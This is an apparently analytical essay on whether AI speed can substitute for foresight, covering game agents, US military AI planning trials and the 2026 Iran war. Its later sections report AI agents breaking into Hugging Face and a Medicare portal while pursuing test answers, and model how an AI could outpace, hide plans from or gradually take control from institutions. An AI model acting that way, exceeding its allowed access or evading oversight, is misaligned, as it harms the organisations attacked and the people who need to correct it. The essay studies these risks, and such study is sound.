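In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) let a slow model advise a fast one during play. The fast model chooses about 15 actions a second, and the slow model sends new advice about once a second. It can send the advice as text or through the "latent bridge", in which a small trained network translates the slow model's internal state into numbers that go straight into the fast model.

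| Game | Fast model alone | With written advice | With the latent bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |

Across seven Atari games and a driving simulator, the bridge tended to help where written advice already improved on the fast model alone, and to have no effect or do harm elsewhere. The gain from the bridge and the gain from written advice had a correlation of 0.93. Li and Shi acknowledge that this is partly because they trained the bridge to imitate the effect of the written advice. Each result is based on only 12 episodes.

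In the driving simulator, the advice didn't help even on a route full of junctions, where planning the turns mattered, because it was out of date by the time it arrived. Giving the fast model the last three pieces of written advice instead of only the latest made things worse, and in RoadRunner every episode then scored zero. Some of the harm came from the mere presence of extra text. The researchers had trained the part of the fast model that chooses actions on inputs without advice, and adding text often changed its choice.

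In Zheng and colleagues' method, program distillation, a language model writes a short control program, tests it, and revises it up to 30 times. The finished program then plays without the model, on an ordinary processor. On 27 tasks, ranging from Pong to making a simulated robot walk, the starting programs averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the programs Claude Opus 5 wrote averaged 0.728. A standard method of training neural networks by trial and error scored 0.656. The better of two decision models similar to Jev scored 0.239, but it had no chance to learn the tasks first.

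The programs finished the whole test in 96 seconds, compared with about 74 hours for that decision model. However, writing them took 23 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. An agent of this kind therefore has two decision cycles. It reacts almost instantly to situations its program covers, but needs most of an hour for one that requires a new program. An opponent who can't outpace the first cycle may still outpace the second by changing the situation often enough.

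### How often to replan

An agent that has to think during the contest must decide when to do so. Say that each new plan costs it 8 points, because it plays badly while it is thinking, and that a plan loses value steadily, so that after t seconds the agent is losing t points a second. If it replans every T seconds, then

average loss per second = 8/T + T/2

An agent loses 8.5 points a second if it replans either every second or every 16 seconds. The best interval is 4 seconds, at which it loses 4 points a second. If the agent thought four times faster, the best interval would fall only to 2 seconds. A faster agent should therefore replan more often, but not in proportion to its speed.

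A fixed interval is also wasteful when nothing has changed, as it was in the tracking model. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) proposes that an agent should plan only when the expected improvement outweighs the computation required and the instability caused by changing plans too often. In the paper, language-model agents trained to do this did better than agents that didn't plan.

Repeatedly changing plans can hurt an agent even if computing takes no time. An agent on a flanking march may never arrive if it keeps switching to a slightly better route. A software agent can waste its moves in the same way, by switching between two good plans.

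More time to think doesn't guarantee a good plan. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on six simple games that don't advance until the player moves. The best model, Gemini-3-flash, won 54% of the time on average. Olets, an older search program that tries out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, did equally well. In Boulderdash, a game of digging under falling rocks, olets won 56% of the time and the language models never won. All nine models are older than GPT-6.1-sol, so newer models may well do better.

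### Is AI automatically fast?

Earlier game-playing programs encouraged the idea that AI is fast by nature. When DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, critics objected that it won partly through bursts of clicks that no human could match. DeepMind put tighter limits on a later version's rate of actions to make the contest a fair test of strategy, and that version still reached the top tier of human players.

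AlphaStar could act quickly because it had already learned from a huge number of practice games. Zheng's programs and Jev's instructions also rely on preparation done beforehand. All three depend on someone knowing in advance which game the agent would play, and on being able to practise it without lasting consequences. Pan and colleagues point out that saved positions may not exist where actions are physical or irreversible. A general-purpose model reasoning about an unfamiliar situation as it unfolds hasn't had this preparation. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to make choices that a child makes in less than one.

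Most of the experiments come from recent preprints and have few trials per result. The agents in RealtimeBench and STAR's main rankings read text descriptions of the game, so they spent no time interpreting a screen. When Li and colleagues gave STAR's models pictures instead, GLM-4.6's sister model took 72 actions a game, compared with 178 with text. The games also give feedback within seconds and have hardly any lead time. No agent had to order a factory, persuade an ally or wait for a report that might be false, so the results don't measure how much long-range foresight is worth in contests where those things matter.

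These results also don't show that AI is slow in general. The fourteen seconds GPT-6.1-sol spends thinking is 21 times as long as the snake takes to move, but it is about 0.02% of a day. If a situation changes only once a day, the model loses almost nothing by thinking, and its paused score of 43.9 is a better guide to its performance than its live score of 1.51.

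## AI in military command

AI tools are already quick by the standards of military staff work. A 14-second delay is fatal in Snake, but it would matter little to a headquarters that needs 20 minutes to draft a plan. The US Air Force has timed AI tools against human planners, and American forces have used them in a war.

### Which steps get shorter

To destroy a mobile missile launcher, a headquarters' staff must find it in the sensor data, choose a weapon, plan the strike, get approval, carry out the strike and check the result. Software mainly shortens the first three steps. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, describes tools from the Pentagon's Project Maven that turn raw sensor feeds into targets faster than any analyst could. Other tools rank weapons or draft "courses of action", the alternative plans from which a commander chooses.

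Software can prepare options sooner, but someone with the authority to order them still has to choose. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force's experiments with these tools. He points out that an air battle manager can't order a space or cyber attack and has to prepare options for a general who can. At Sedan in 1940, General Lafontaine already had a plan but spent part of the night looking for someone to approve it.

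Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect AI to do well in logistics because the data are plentiful and the goals are clear. But while AI can improve delivery schedules, it doesn't make the trucks faster or decide what a government wants from a war.

If a 120-minute cycle includes 19 minutes of drafting the plan, cutting the drafting to one minute shortens the cycle to 102 minutes. The headquarters then works about 1.2 times as fast.

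### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. Each tested a different step: identifying possible actions against a target, matching weapons to targets, and drafting full courses of action.

The U.S. Department of War's official account of the second experiment, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that machines answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people and were about as accurate. A Space Force general on the programme gave less impressive figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that machines took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the machines' options, such as an infrared-guided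 weapon for a cloudy day, weren't workable.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as people took to draft their own. In practice, the software would also have to rank the solutions, and the officer would look only at the top few.

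Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third experiment, the tools drafted plans in under a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were workable.

Ohlund added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. Under pressure, people forgot parts of them, but the best tools didn't. But the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the text beforehand, and the "under a minute" time doesn't include that work.

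The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for people in general. The published accounts don't give an average for the other tools or a score for the best human team. The scores rate only the plans, so they don't show how the plans would have fared against an enemy who reacted. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced storms and airfield closures themselves. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

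In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three steps. One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment but gives no times or scores. In that article, Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time", and that the experiments were moving on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

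### The case for acceleration

Some attacks leave no time for a person to decide. White lists the Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome defence systems, which predict where an incoming threat will be and fire automatically. Even Talbert (2026), whose War on the Rocks article *The Triage Trap* mostly warns about speed, accepts that missile defence and intercepting drone swarms may need machines to act faster than people.

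Speed also keeps options open. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber with several possible approaches, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling and protection. A machine can work out all of them, so the commander can switch if the situation changes.

Slower planning is not necessarily more careful. In the third experiment, people under pressure produced more unworkable plans than workable ones, and bad plans can also kill people. If a commander has an hour to decide, an AI draft that takes one minute leaves 59 minutes to question it, while a staff draft that takes 19 minutes leaves 41. An initially sceptical lieutenant in the experiment described some of the AI drafts as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

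This benefit depends on what superiors do with the time. They can leave it for questions, or they can ask for more targets.

### The war with Iran

The United States used AI heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, together with Anthropic's language model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

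That averages about 340 a day, but only about 325 a day after the first day. The high first-day figure may partly reflect targets that staff had prepared before the war. The totals can't show how much AI contributed, because nobody has published a count of what the same forces could have struck without it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) notes that key details remain largely hidden.

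Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that his command used AI and said that humans made the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of the think tank RUSI said the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. If so, commanders used at least some of the time they saved to create more targets.

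On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. The Arms Control Association reports more than 170 deaths, mostly students, and cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says the likely cause was outdated intelligence about a site next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, rather than an AI error. It adds that people had checked the target against satellite images. If that is right, human review didn't prevent the strike because the reviewers also missed that the intelligence was outdated.

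### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. A headquarters might have software that gives an 80% chance that a building is an arms store. Whether to strike depends on how its commander weighs the benefit of hitting an arms store against the harm of hitting something else:

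strike if probability > harm / (harm + benefit)

If the harm of a mistake is three times the benefit of a success, the threshold is 75% and the commander should strike. With the same prediction, the commander should hold off if the harm is nine times the benefit, because the threshold rises to 90%.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, because the two are complements. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and judgement is easy to specify, and people where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, as in strategy. They return to the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they warn that the good data and clear judgement AI needs may not be available in war.

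The first version dates from 2020, before language models could draft a plan from a written briefing. The tools in the Air Force's trials seem to do more than fill in missing information. But people still supplied the commander's purpose in the briefing, so the trials don't refute the distinction. A model could perhaps blur the distinction by learning to predict what a commander would decide, though this would work better in familiar cases than in new ones.

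Commanders can also make the judgement in advance. White describes a shift from Boyd's loop to "predict-act", in which a system acts automatically once its confidence passes a preset level. This reverses mission command, since a senior officer sets the rule and no subordinate on the spot can depart from it. The machine has to predict the enemy's next move, and the commander has to foresee the situations in which the rule will apply.

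In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson argues that the rush to shorten the loop neglects orientation, the step Boyd thought mattered most. In his view, AI trained on past data lacks the context to recognise that a situation is new, and commanders who rely on it will be less prepared for surprises. He doubts that armies can confine AI's effects to tactics, because tactical decisions have strategic consequences.

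Johnson's argument is mostly conceptual, and he goes too far when he claims that AI can't reliably complement human decision-makers. The best tool in the third DASH experiment did much better than people on problems unfamiliar to both. But the organisers had told it which facts mattered and given it the performance figures for each weapon. In a real surprise, the commander's main difficulty may be that the briefing is wrong. The Air Force didn't test that, so Johnson could still be right about the cases that worry him most.

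### Approval as a formality

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund explains that a human "in the loop" helps create the options. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. A person decides in both cases, but a person "on the loop" may know very little about the alternatives.

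Talbert calls this the "triage trap". He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people see several options and place too much trust in the one the machine recommends. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews had human observations that contradicted their system's classifications but trusted the system, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other options, so telling the officer to be more sceptical won't restore them.

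Time pressure makes both problems worse. Johnson cites studies in which people deferred to machines more readily when a task was demanding, stressful and urgent. Armies most want the machines' speed under these same conditions. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations they can't fully audit.

Talbert proposes that the person who finds a target shouldn't be the one who authorises the strike. He wants analysts to record their own view before they see the machine's confidence score, and officers to give a one-sentence reason for each strike. He also wants doctrine to require that systems show rival explanations and alternative targets. These measures take time and staff, and he would relax some of them for missile defence. He offers no measurements of how well they work, although an experiment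 like DASH could easily test them.

### Errors that spread before anyone notices

A faster process makes more mistakes before anyone can correct them, even if it is no less accurate:

wrong targets before correction = targets per day × share wrong × days to notice

Suppose 2% of a headquarters' targets are wrong and staff need five days to find the fault. At 30 strikes a day, the headquarters hits three wrong targets before the fault is found. At 340 a day, it hits 34, and staff would have to find the fault in under 11 hours to keep the number at three. Speeding up targeting without speeding up the assessment of results shortens only half of the decision cycle.

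Opponents can cause such errors on purpose. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, an AI watching hotel cameras lost track of a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. A human analyst later recognised his walk. Talbert also cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces, and the deceived side lost about half its strength. Neither case shows how often deception works.

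### Two automated sides

White's worst case is a "flash war", in which a sensor fault leads one side's system to predict an attack with high confidence and strike first. The other side's system responds automatically, and the exchange is out of control before leaders know there is a crisis. He compares it to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs helped erase roughly a trillion dollars within minutes.

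Whether this spiral occurs depends on how strongly each side responds to the other, while speed determines how long leaders have to stop it. If each response is 1.2 times as strong as the action that provoked it, the exchange is about six times as violent after ten responses. Leaders have ten days to intervene before that point if each response takes a day, and ten minutes if each takes a minute. If each response is only 0.8 times as strong as the last, the exchange fades to about a tenth of its original strength after ten responses, however fast they come.

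White's remedies address both. He proposes circuit breakers and automatic responses that default to defence or standby when the system is uncertain. He would also require near-certainty before a system acts in an unclear crisis. That is sensible but less safe than it sounds, since a system that is right 99% of the time will still be wrong ten times in 1,000 alerts. Johnson adds that no one has real data on nuclear war, so a system's confidence there would rest on simulations.

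The comparison with finance also overlooks that an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, while two hostile states have no authority over them that can stop both sides. However, most of the fully automatic systems that White lists shoot down incoming weapons, and destroying a missile in flight gives the other side much less reason to escalate than a first strike does. The flash war remains hypothetical, but the risk would rise sharply if states allowed systems to attack on a prediction alone.

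### When both sides have the tools

The same AI tool can speed up one side proportionally more than the other. In one example, AI cuts the time both sides need to draft a plan from 19 minutes to one. Side A needs another 41 minutes for everything else and side B needs 101, so side A's total time falls by 30% and side B's by 15%.

| Who uses AI | A's cycle | B's cycle | A's cycles for each of B's |
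|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 2.0 |
| Only B | 60 minutes | 102 minutes | 1.7 |
| Only A | 42 minutes | 120 minutes | 2.9 |
| Both | 42 minutes | 102 minutes | 2.4 |

When both sides adopt the tools, A's lead grows from 2.0 to 2.4, because the remaining delays now make up more of each cycle. B still has to adopt them, since it would be even further behind if only A did. But B would gain more by letting junior officers approve plans or by moving its supplies closer. If B were slow only because its staff drafted slowly, the same software would bring it level with A.

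The two sides may not get AI targeting tools at the same time. In a Lawfare podcast, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues that these tools need surveillance networks, data pipelines and strike forces that take decades and billions of dollars to build, so they will spread slowly and unevenly. A rich state could therefore keep its lead for years, and most of that lead would come from investments it had the foresight to make earlier.

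NATO's command and control centre argued that faster targeting helps mainly at the tactical level. If so, a side that can't match it has reason to compete in other ways. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such opponents to spread disinformation, poison data and try to split alliances, which would make wars longer and less decisive. Faster strikes do little against these methods, and if a strike hits the wrong building, opponents can use that real mistake in their disinformation campaign.

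## Fast AI against slow institutions

An army that faces a quicker opponent can buy the same AI tools. Some writers worry about a different contest, in which an AI pursues goals of its own against governments, companies and courts. The argument that it could win without being good at prediction goes like this:

1. The AI acts faster than institutions respond.
2. It can make small gains one after another, and each needs only a short forecast.
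3. The gains add up before a response arrives.
4. Poor long-range prediction therefore doesn't stop the AI from getting the upper hand.

A frontier model that takes 14 seconds to choose a move in Snake still decides far faster than a government ministry. The size of that gap matters, as does what the AI can gain while the ministry is deciding.

### MIRI's case from speed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people, relies heavily on speed in its argument that such AI is dangerous. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI expects such an AI to defeat humanity through better technology, as a modern army would defeat a medieval one.

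MIRI accepts that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it argues that a very fast AI could prepare each test as carefully as engineers prepare a space probe, and so need fewer tests. It also expects the AI to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which could run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment.

The space probe example fits poorly with the view that speed can replace foresight, because engineers can't retrieve a probe to repair it and so have to predict how it will behave. The AI in MIRI's argument uses its extra thinking time to make better predictions, and the limits of forecasting determine how much that helps. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that a fast AI would be dangerous than to the claim that a fast AI with poor foresight would be dangerous.

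### Response times in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents give rough figures for how long institutions take to notice what an AI has done. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face* (2026).

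Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports about 17,600 actions over several days, or about four a minute if they all fell within the three days of the main intrusion.

Hugging Face, which could see the attack, responded much sooner than OpenAI, which took nine days to realise that the attacking agents were its own. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told Satter and colleagues that the company often runs several tests at once, at high speed, and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. If that contributed here, the agents' speed slowed the human response as well as speeding up the attack.

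A later finding suggests that OpenAI had more time than this. In September, an independent researcher found signs that the agents had probed Hugging Face on 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. That was 59 days before the main intrusion, and an outside expert called it a "clear warning sign". Even a fairly slow company can act in that time if it knows there is a problem. But warnings look clearer in hindsight, as Wohlstetter found with Pearl Harbor, and OpenAI would have had to pick this one out of an enormous number of test runs.

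In the other incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the agent entered |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
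| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. There are 84 days from 18 June to 10 September, but that count mixes two time zones.

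OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The government took nine of the 92 days, so even if it had passed on messages instantly, the total would have been only about a tenth shorter.

OpenAI says it has since become quicker. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors its tests live. He said this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports. It's unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from its discovery.

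Two incidents are too few to establish a typical response time. They may well make institutions look quicker than they are, because the figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. These agents were also trying to get test answers and health statistics, and an AI trying to gain power would have more reason to hide.

### When small gains add up

A slow response does the most harm if each gain helps the AI make the next one. Suppose an AI's resources, such as money and computers, grow by a share g every day. Every D days an institution responds and removes a share r of them. The AI gets stronger from one response to the next only if

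(1 + g)^D × (1 − r) > 1

The table gives the daily growth the AI needs, using response times from the 2026 incidents.

| Time between responses | Each response removes 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 41% | 216% | 900% |
| 9 days | 8% | 29% | 67% |
| 83 days | 0.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

If the institution responds every 83 days, an AI that grows by 6% a day still comes out ahead when each response removes 99% of its resources. If the institution responds every two days, the AI must grow tenfold a day to survive the same losses. The institution can therefore contain the AI with quite weak responses if they are quick, but slow responses have to remove almost all of the AI's resources.

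Few things can grow by 6% a day for 83 days, which would multiply them about 126 times. Stolen money or copied software might grow that fast for a while, but anything that has to be built has a lead time that faster thinking doesn't shorten. Many gains don't grow at all. In the email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent kept its access to the Medicare portal. If the agent did lose access, it gained nothing further from the 83 days.

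However, no response can reverse some losses, such as the exposure of a secret or a death. In those cases r is zero, and the harm adds up no matter how slowly it grows.

### A thousand plans at once

In an online discussion of AI takeover, one commenter suggested that an AI might not need a single plan. The commenter had heard that chess programs change their plans constantly, while human players stick to one or two lines of attack. People need a simple strategy they can coordinate around, such as an amphibious invasion of northern France, but an AI with a far larger working memory could pursue a thousand plans at once. Another participant added that it could have a separate plan for each country, and that most of these plans wouldn't interfere with each other.

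If this worked, the AI would need much less foresight, because it wouldn't have to know in advance which plan would succeed. It could put more effort into whichever plans were going well, as Hedge does with the supply officer's roads.

The commenter also passed on a good reply, which is that the suggestion assumes planning is easy for AI agents, while agents built on language models are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first AIs capable of threatening people might therefore plan less than people do. A much stronger AI might not have this weakness, but weaker ones will exist first, and their failed attempts would warn people.

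The Hugging Face intrusion counts partly against that reply. Shivam reports that the agents changed tactics when earlier attempts failed, and that investigators saw thousands of small decisions made in sequence, without a fixed script. So by mid-2026, AI agents could keep recovering from failures for days in a setting where they soon learned whether an action had worked. This doesn't show that they could recover from a setback in a year-long plan, where the cause of the failure may be unclear and there may be no chance to try again.

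Many plans, like many parallel attempts, also make discovery more likely. An AI with a thousand plans would have to hold each plan's chance of alerting someone to about one in 9,500 to keep the overall chance below 10%. The same AI would have written every plan, so investigators who found one would know what to look for. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company searched hundreds of millions of its own records for similar behaviour and found no cases on Australian sites.

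An AI could lower the risk by making most of the plans look like ordinary business, but it would then need to predict what its opponents will find suspicious.

### Power stations, reserves and laws

Institutions have some advantages that don't depend on speed. Governments and companies control the buildings, power lines and chips that AI runs on. If an AI can run in only one data centre, a technician who needs an hour to cut the power can still stop it. But if it has copies elsewhere, someone has to find them all, which takes much longer.

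MIRI wants governments to prepare for this by building what it calls an "off switch". They would identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle in advance who gives the order to shut down. MIRI expects that without this preparation the response would be late and confused, with disputes over jurisdiction and challenges in court. An off switch helps only as long as governments are willing to use it, and MIRI warns that shutting AI down will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it.

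Redundancy helps because an attacker has to succeed several times. If an AI has an 80% chance of disabling each of five independent power grids, it has only a 33% chance of disabling them all. But if all five run the same software and one attack works on every grid, the chance is back to 80%. A reserve that differs from the main system protects much better than an identical copy. The defender also has to keep the reserve free, which France failed to do with its Seventh Army in 1940.

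Institutions can also act on a very large scale once something alarms them. The Soviet Union formed 144 new divisions in about six weeks in 1941. Australia's response to the Medicare incident was much smaller, but it too went far beyond the original event. By 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and announced a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Albanese had described the incident's privacy consequences as minor, but the incident may change the rules for every AI company in the country.

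Most of this is still planned. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks, but UA.News says the review only asked the government to consider this. In September, a minister hoped to pass legislation in early 2027. That would be more than six months after the agent entered the portal, and a more hostile AI could do a great deal in that time.

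An AI that makes a small gain may lose far more if the gain alarms people. Keeping every step small might not prevent this, because institutions don't react in proportion to the damage. The same intrusion might pass unnoticed one month and prompt a new law the next. An AI that can't forecast politics would have trouble knowing when to stop.

### Responses authorised in advance

An institution can also deliberate for months about a rule and then apply it within seconds. If a rule had required developers to report incidents within 48 hours of finding them, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI about 27 days sooner. A rule that sent such reports straight to the agency's round-the-clock security staff would have saved about another day and a half, because the email sat unread in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found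 the incident. That would have required better monitoring.

The Australian government has told its agencies that AI is cutting the time a cyber attack takes from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, advise organisations to test their response plans before an attack and focus on containing it quickly, according to Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*.

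The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* asks company boards to accept a higher risk of brief outages of online services and faulty repairs so that their companies can respond faster. A board that has agreed to this in advance doesn't need to meet during an attack. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* is more cautious and recommends automatic repairs only where they would cause little disruption.

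False alarms explain much of this caution. Suppose a company runs a million AI agents a day and ten of them do something dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten, but also flags one in every thousand harmless agents. The company gets about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of them are real. The 1,000 false alarms do little harm if each one pauses a single agent until someone has looked at it, but if each one disconnects a hospital or a payment system, they do far more harm than the dangerous agents would.

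An attacker could also set off the alarms on purpose, using the defender's own rule to shut down the hospital. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that automated actions without adequate safeguards can give attackers new ways in. A fixed rule is also predictable, so an opponent who has learned how it works can plan around it, as the planner did against Hedge.

It therefore makes sense to automate responses that are small and easy to reverse, and leave drastic ones to people. But this would not stop an attack that requires a drastic response and finishes before anyone can approve one. To stop such an attack, an institution would have to authorise a drastic response in advance and accept that it will sometimes happen by mistake.

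### Humans with AI assistants

Institutions may also become faster by using AI themselves. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is therefore between AI systems with long-term goals and humans assisted by "short-term" AI, meaning systems that produce work people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both have excellent engineers, so the main difference is who sets the long-term strategy. Given their view of long horizons, they expect the AI chief executive to have at most a small edge.

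Barak and Edelman also think an AI chief executive would be hard to trust. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to raise the firm's market share, and a human could check that reasoning. An AI chief executive might have a plan with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of possible replies. The board would have to follow the plan blindly for years before seeing any benefit, and they doubt that a sensible board would do so.

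This is a good answer to an AI that wins through superior foresight, but a much weaker one to an AI that wins through speed. Suppose the human chief executive takes a day to approve what her advisers propose, and the AI chief executive takes a minute. If a new product takes 90 days to launch, the human firm is about 1% slower. In a price war where the AI firm changes its prices every hour, the human firm is always about a day behind. Its chief executive can catch up by letting software set prices within limits she has chosen. But if she does the same with purchasing, hiring and advertising, it becomes less and less clear that a human is running the firm.

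A reader of the essay objects to the way it sorts jobs. Scientists often follow long programmes. Richard Hamilton, for example, had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many companies, by contrast, care mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. If good engineering also needs long-range planning, an AI that is good at engineering will have learned to plan far ahead, and humans couldn't get its help without accepting that ability.

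Barak and Edelman expect AI trained on short tasks to have short-term goals. For example, an AI programmer that gets a separate reward for each task has no reason to do one task badly to make later ones easier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are consistent with this, since they were trying to get the answers to a test. But they did serious damage without any long-term goal, so narrow aims don't guarantee that an assistant will keep serving its owner's interests. Barak and Edelman accept that AI with short-term goals carries its own risks.

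One critic of MIRI expects AI that is roughly as good as people at many jobs to exist for several years before AI that is vastly better. People could use those years to improve their defences with the weaker systems' help, and the critic thinks three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI's view compares this to raising a dragon. However slowly it grows, its owners must still be right about how it will behave when it first becomes strong enough to burn down the city, and they can't test that while it is small. The critic answers that a small dragon's behaviour may still be a good guide, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

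The dragon is a strong objection to trusting a powerful AI because weaker ones behaved well, but less so to using those weaker systems for defence. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write much more software with a mathematical proof that it meets its security requirements. People can check such a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. Fewer attacks succeed against software like that, so its defenders have less need to react quickly.

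### Winning engagements and keeping control

To break into a computer system, an AI only needs to predict what its next few actions will do, and if it is wrong, it can usually try something else within seconds. The argument from speed holds up well for attacks like this, and the 2026 incidents support it. But the agents in those incidents kept nothing that would have made them harder to stop a month later.

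Lasting control is a different task because the AI would have to keep its computers powered and repaired for years, prevent anyone from building a rival, and hold on to its gains once its opponents knew about it. Those opponents might also put aside their quarrels, as Napoleon's did. An AI that can't foresee such reactions has to correct its course after each one. It can do that only as long as none of its mistakes is fatal, and acting faster gives it more chances to make a fatal one.

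The AI MIRI describes avoids this problem by making itself undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively. That plan requires a lot of foresight. The AI has to judge how strong it must be, how people will respond and whether a rival will appear if it waits, without being able to practice first. It may lose its chance if it is too cautious, but if it strikes too early, alarmed institutions can use all their advantages against it.

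An AI seems to need less foresight to gain control if people hand it over themselves. Suppose a government lets AI draft its budgets, then run its tax offices, and then manage its power grid, because it does each job faster and more cheaply than people did. After fifteen years, nobody remembers how to do these jobs without it. The bakery that ended up selling pizza changed in the same way, and neither the AI nor the government needs to have predicted the result. If the AI then began to act against people's interests, it would already be in a position that it could hardly have seized by force. Its speed would have helped it get there by making it useful, and the government could have avoided this only by looking further ahead than the next saving.
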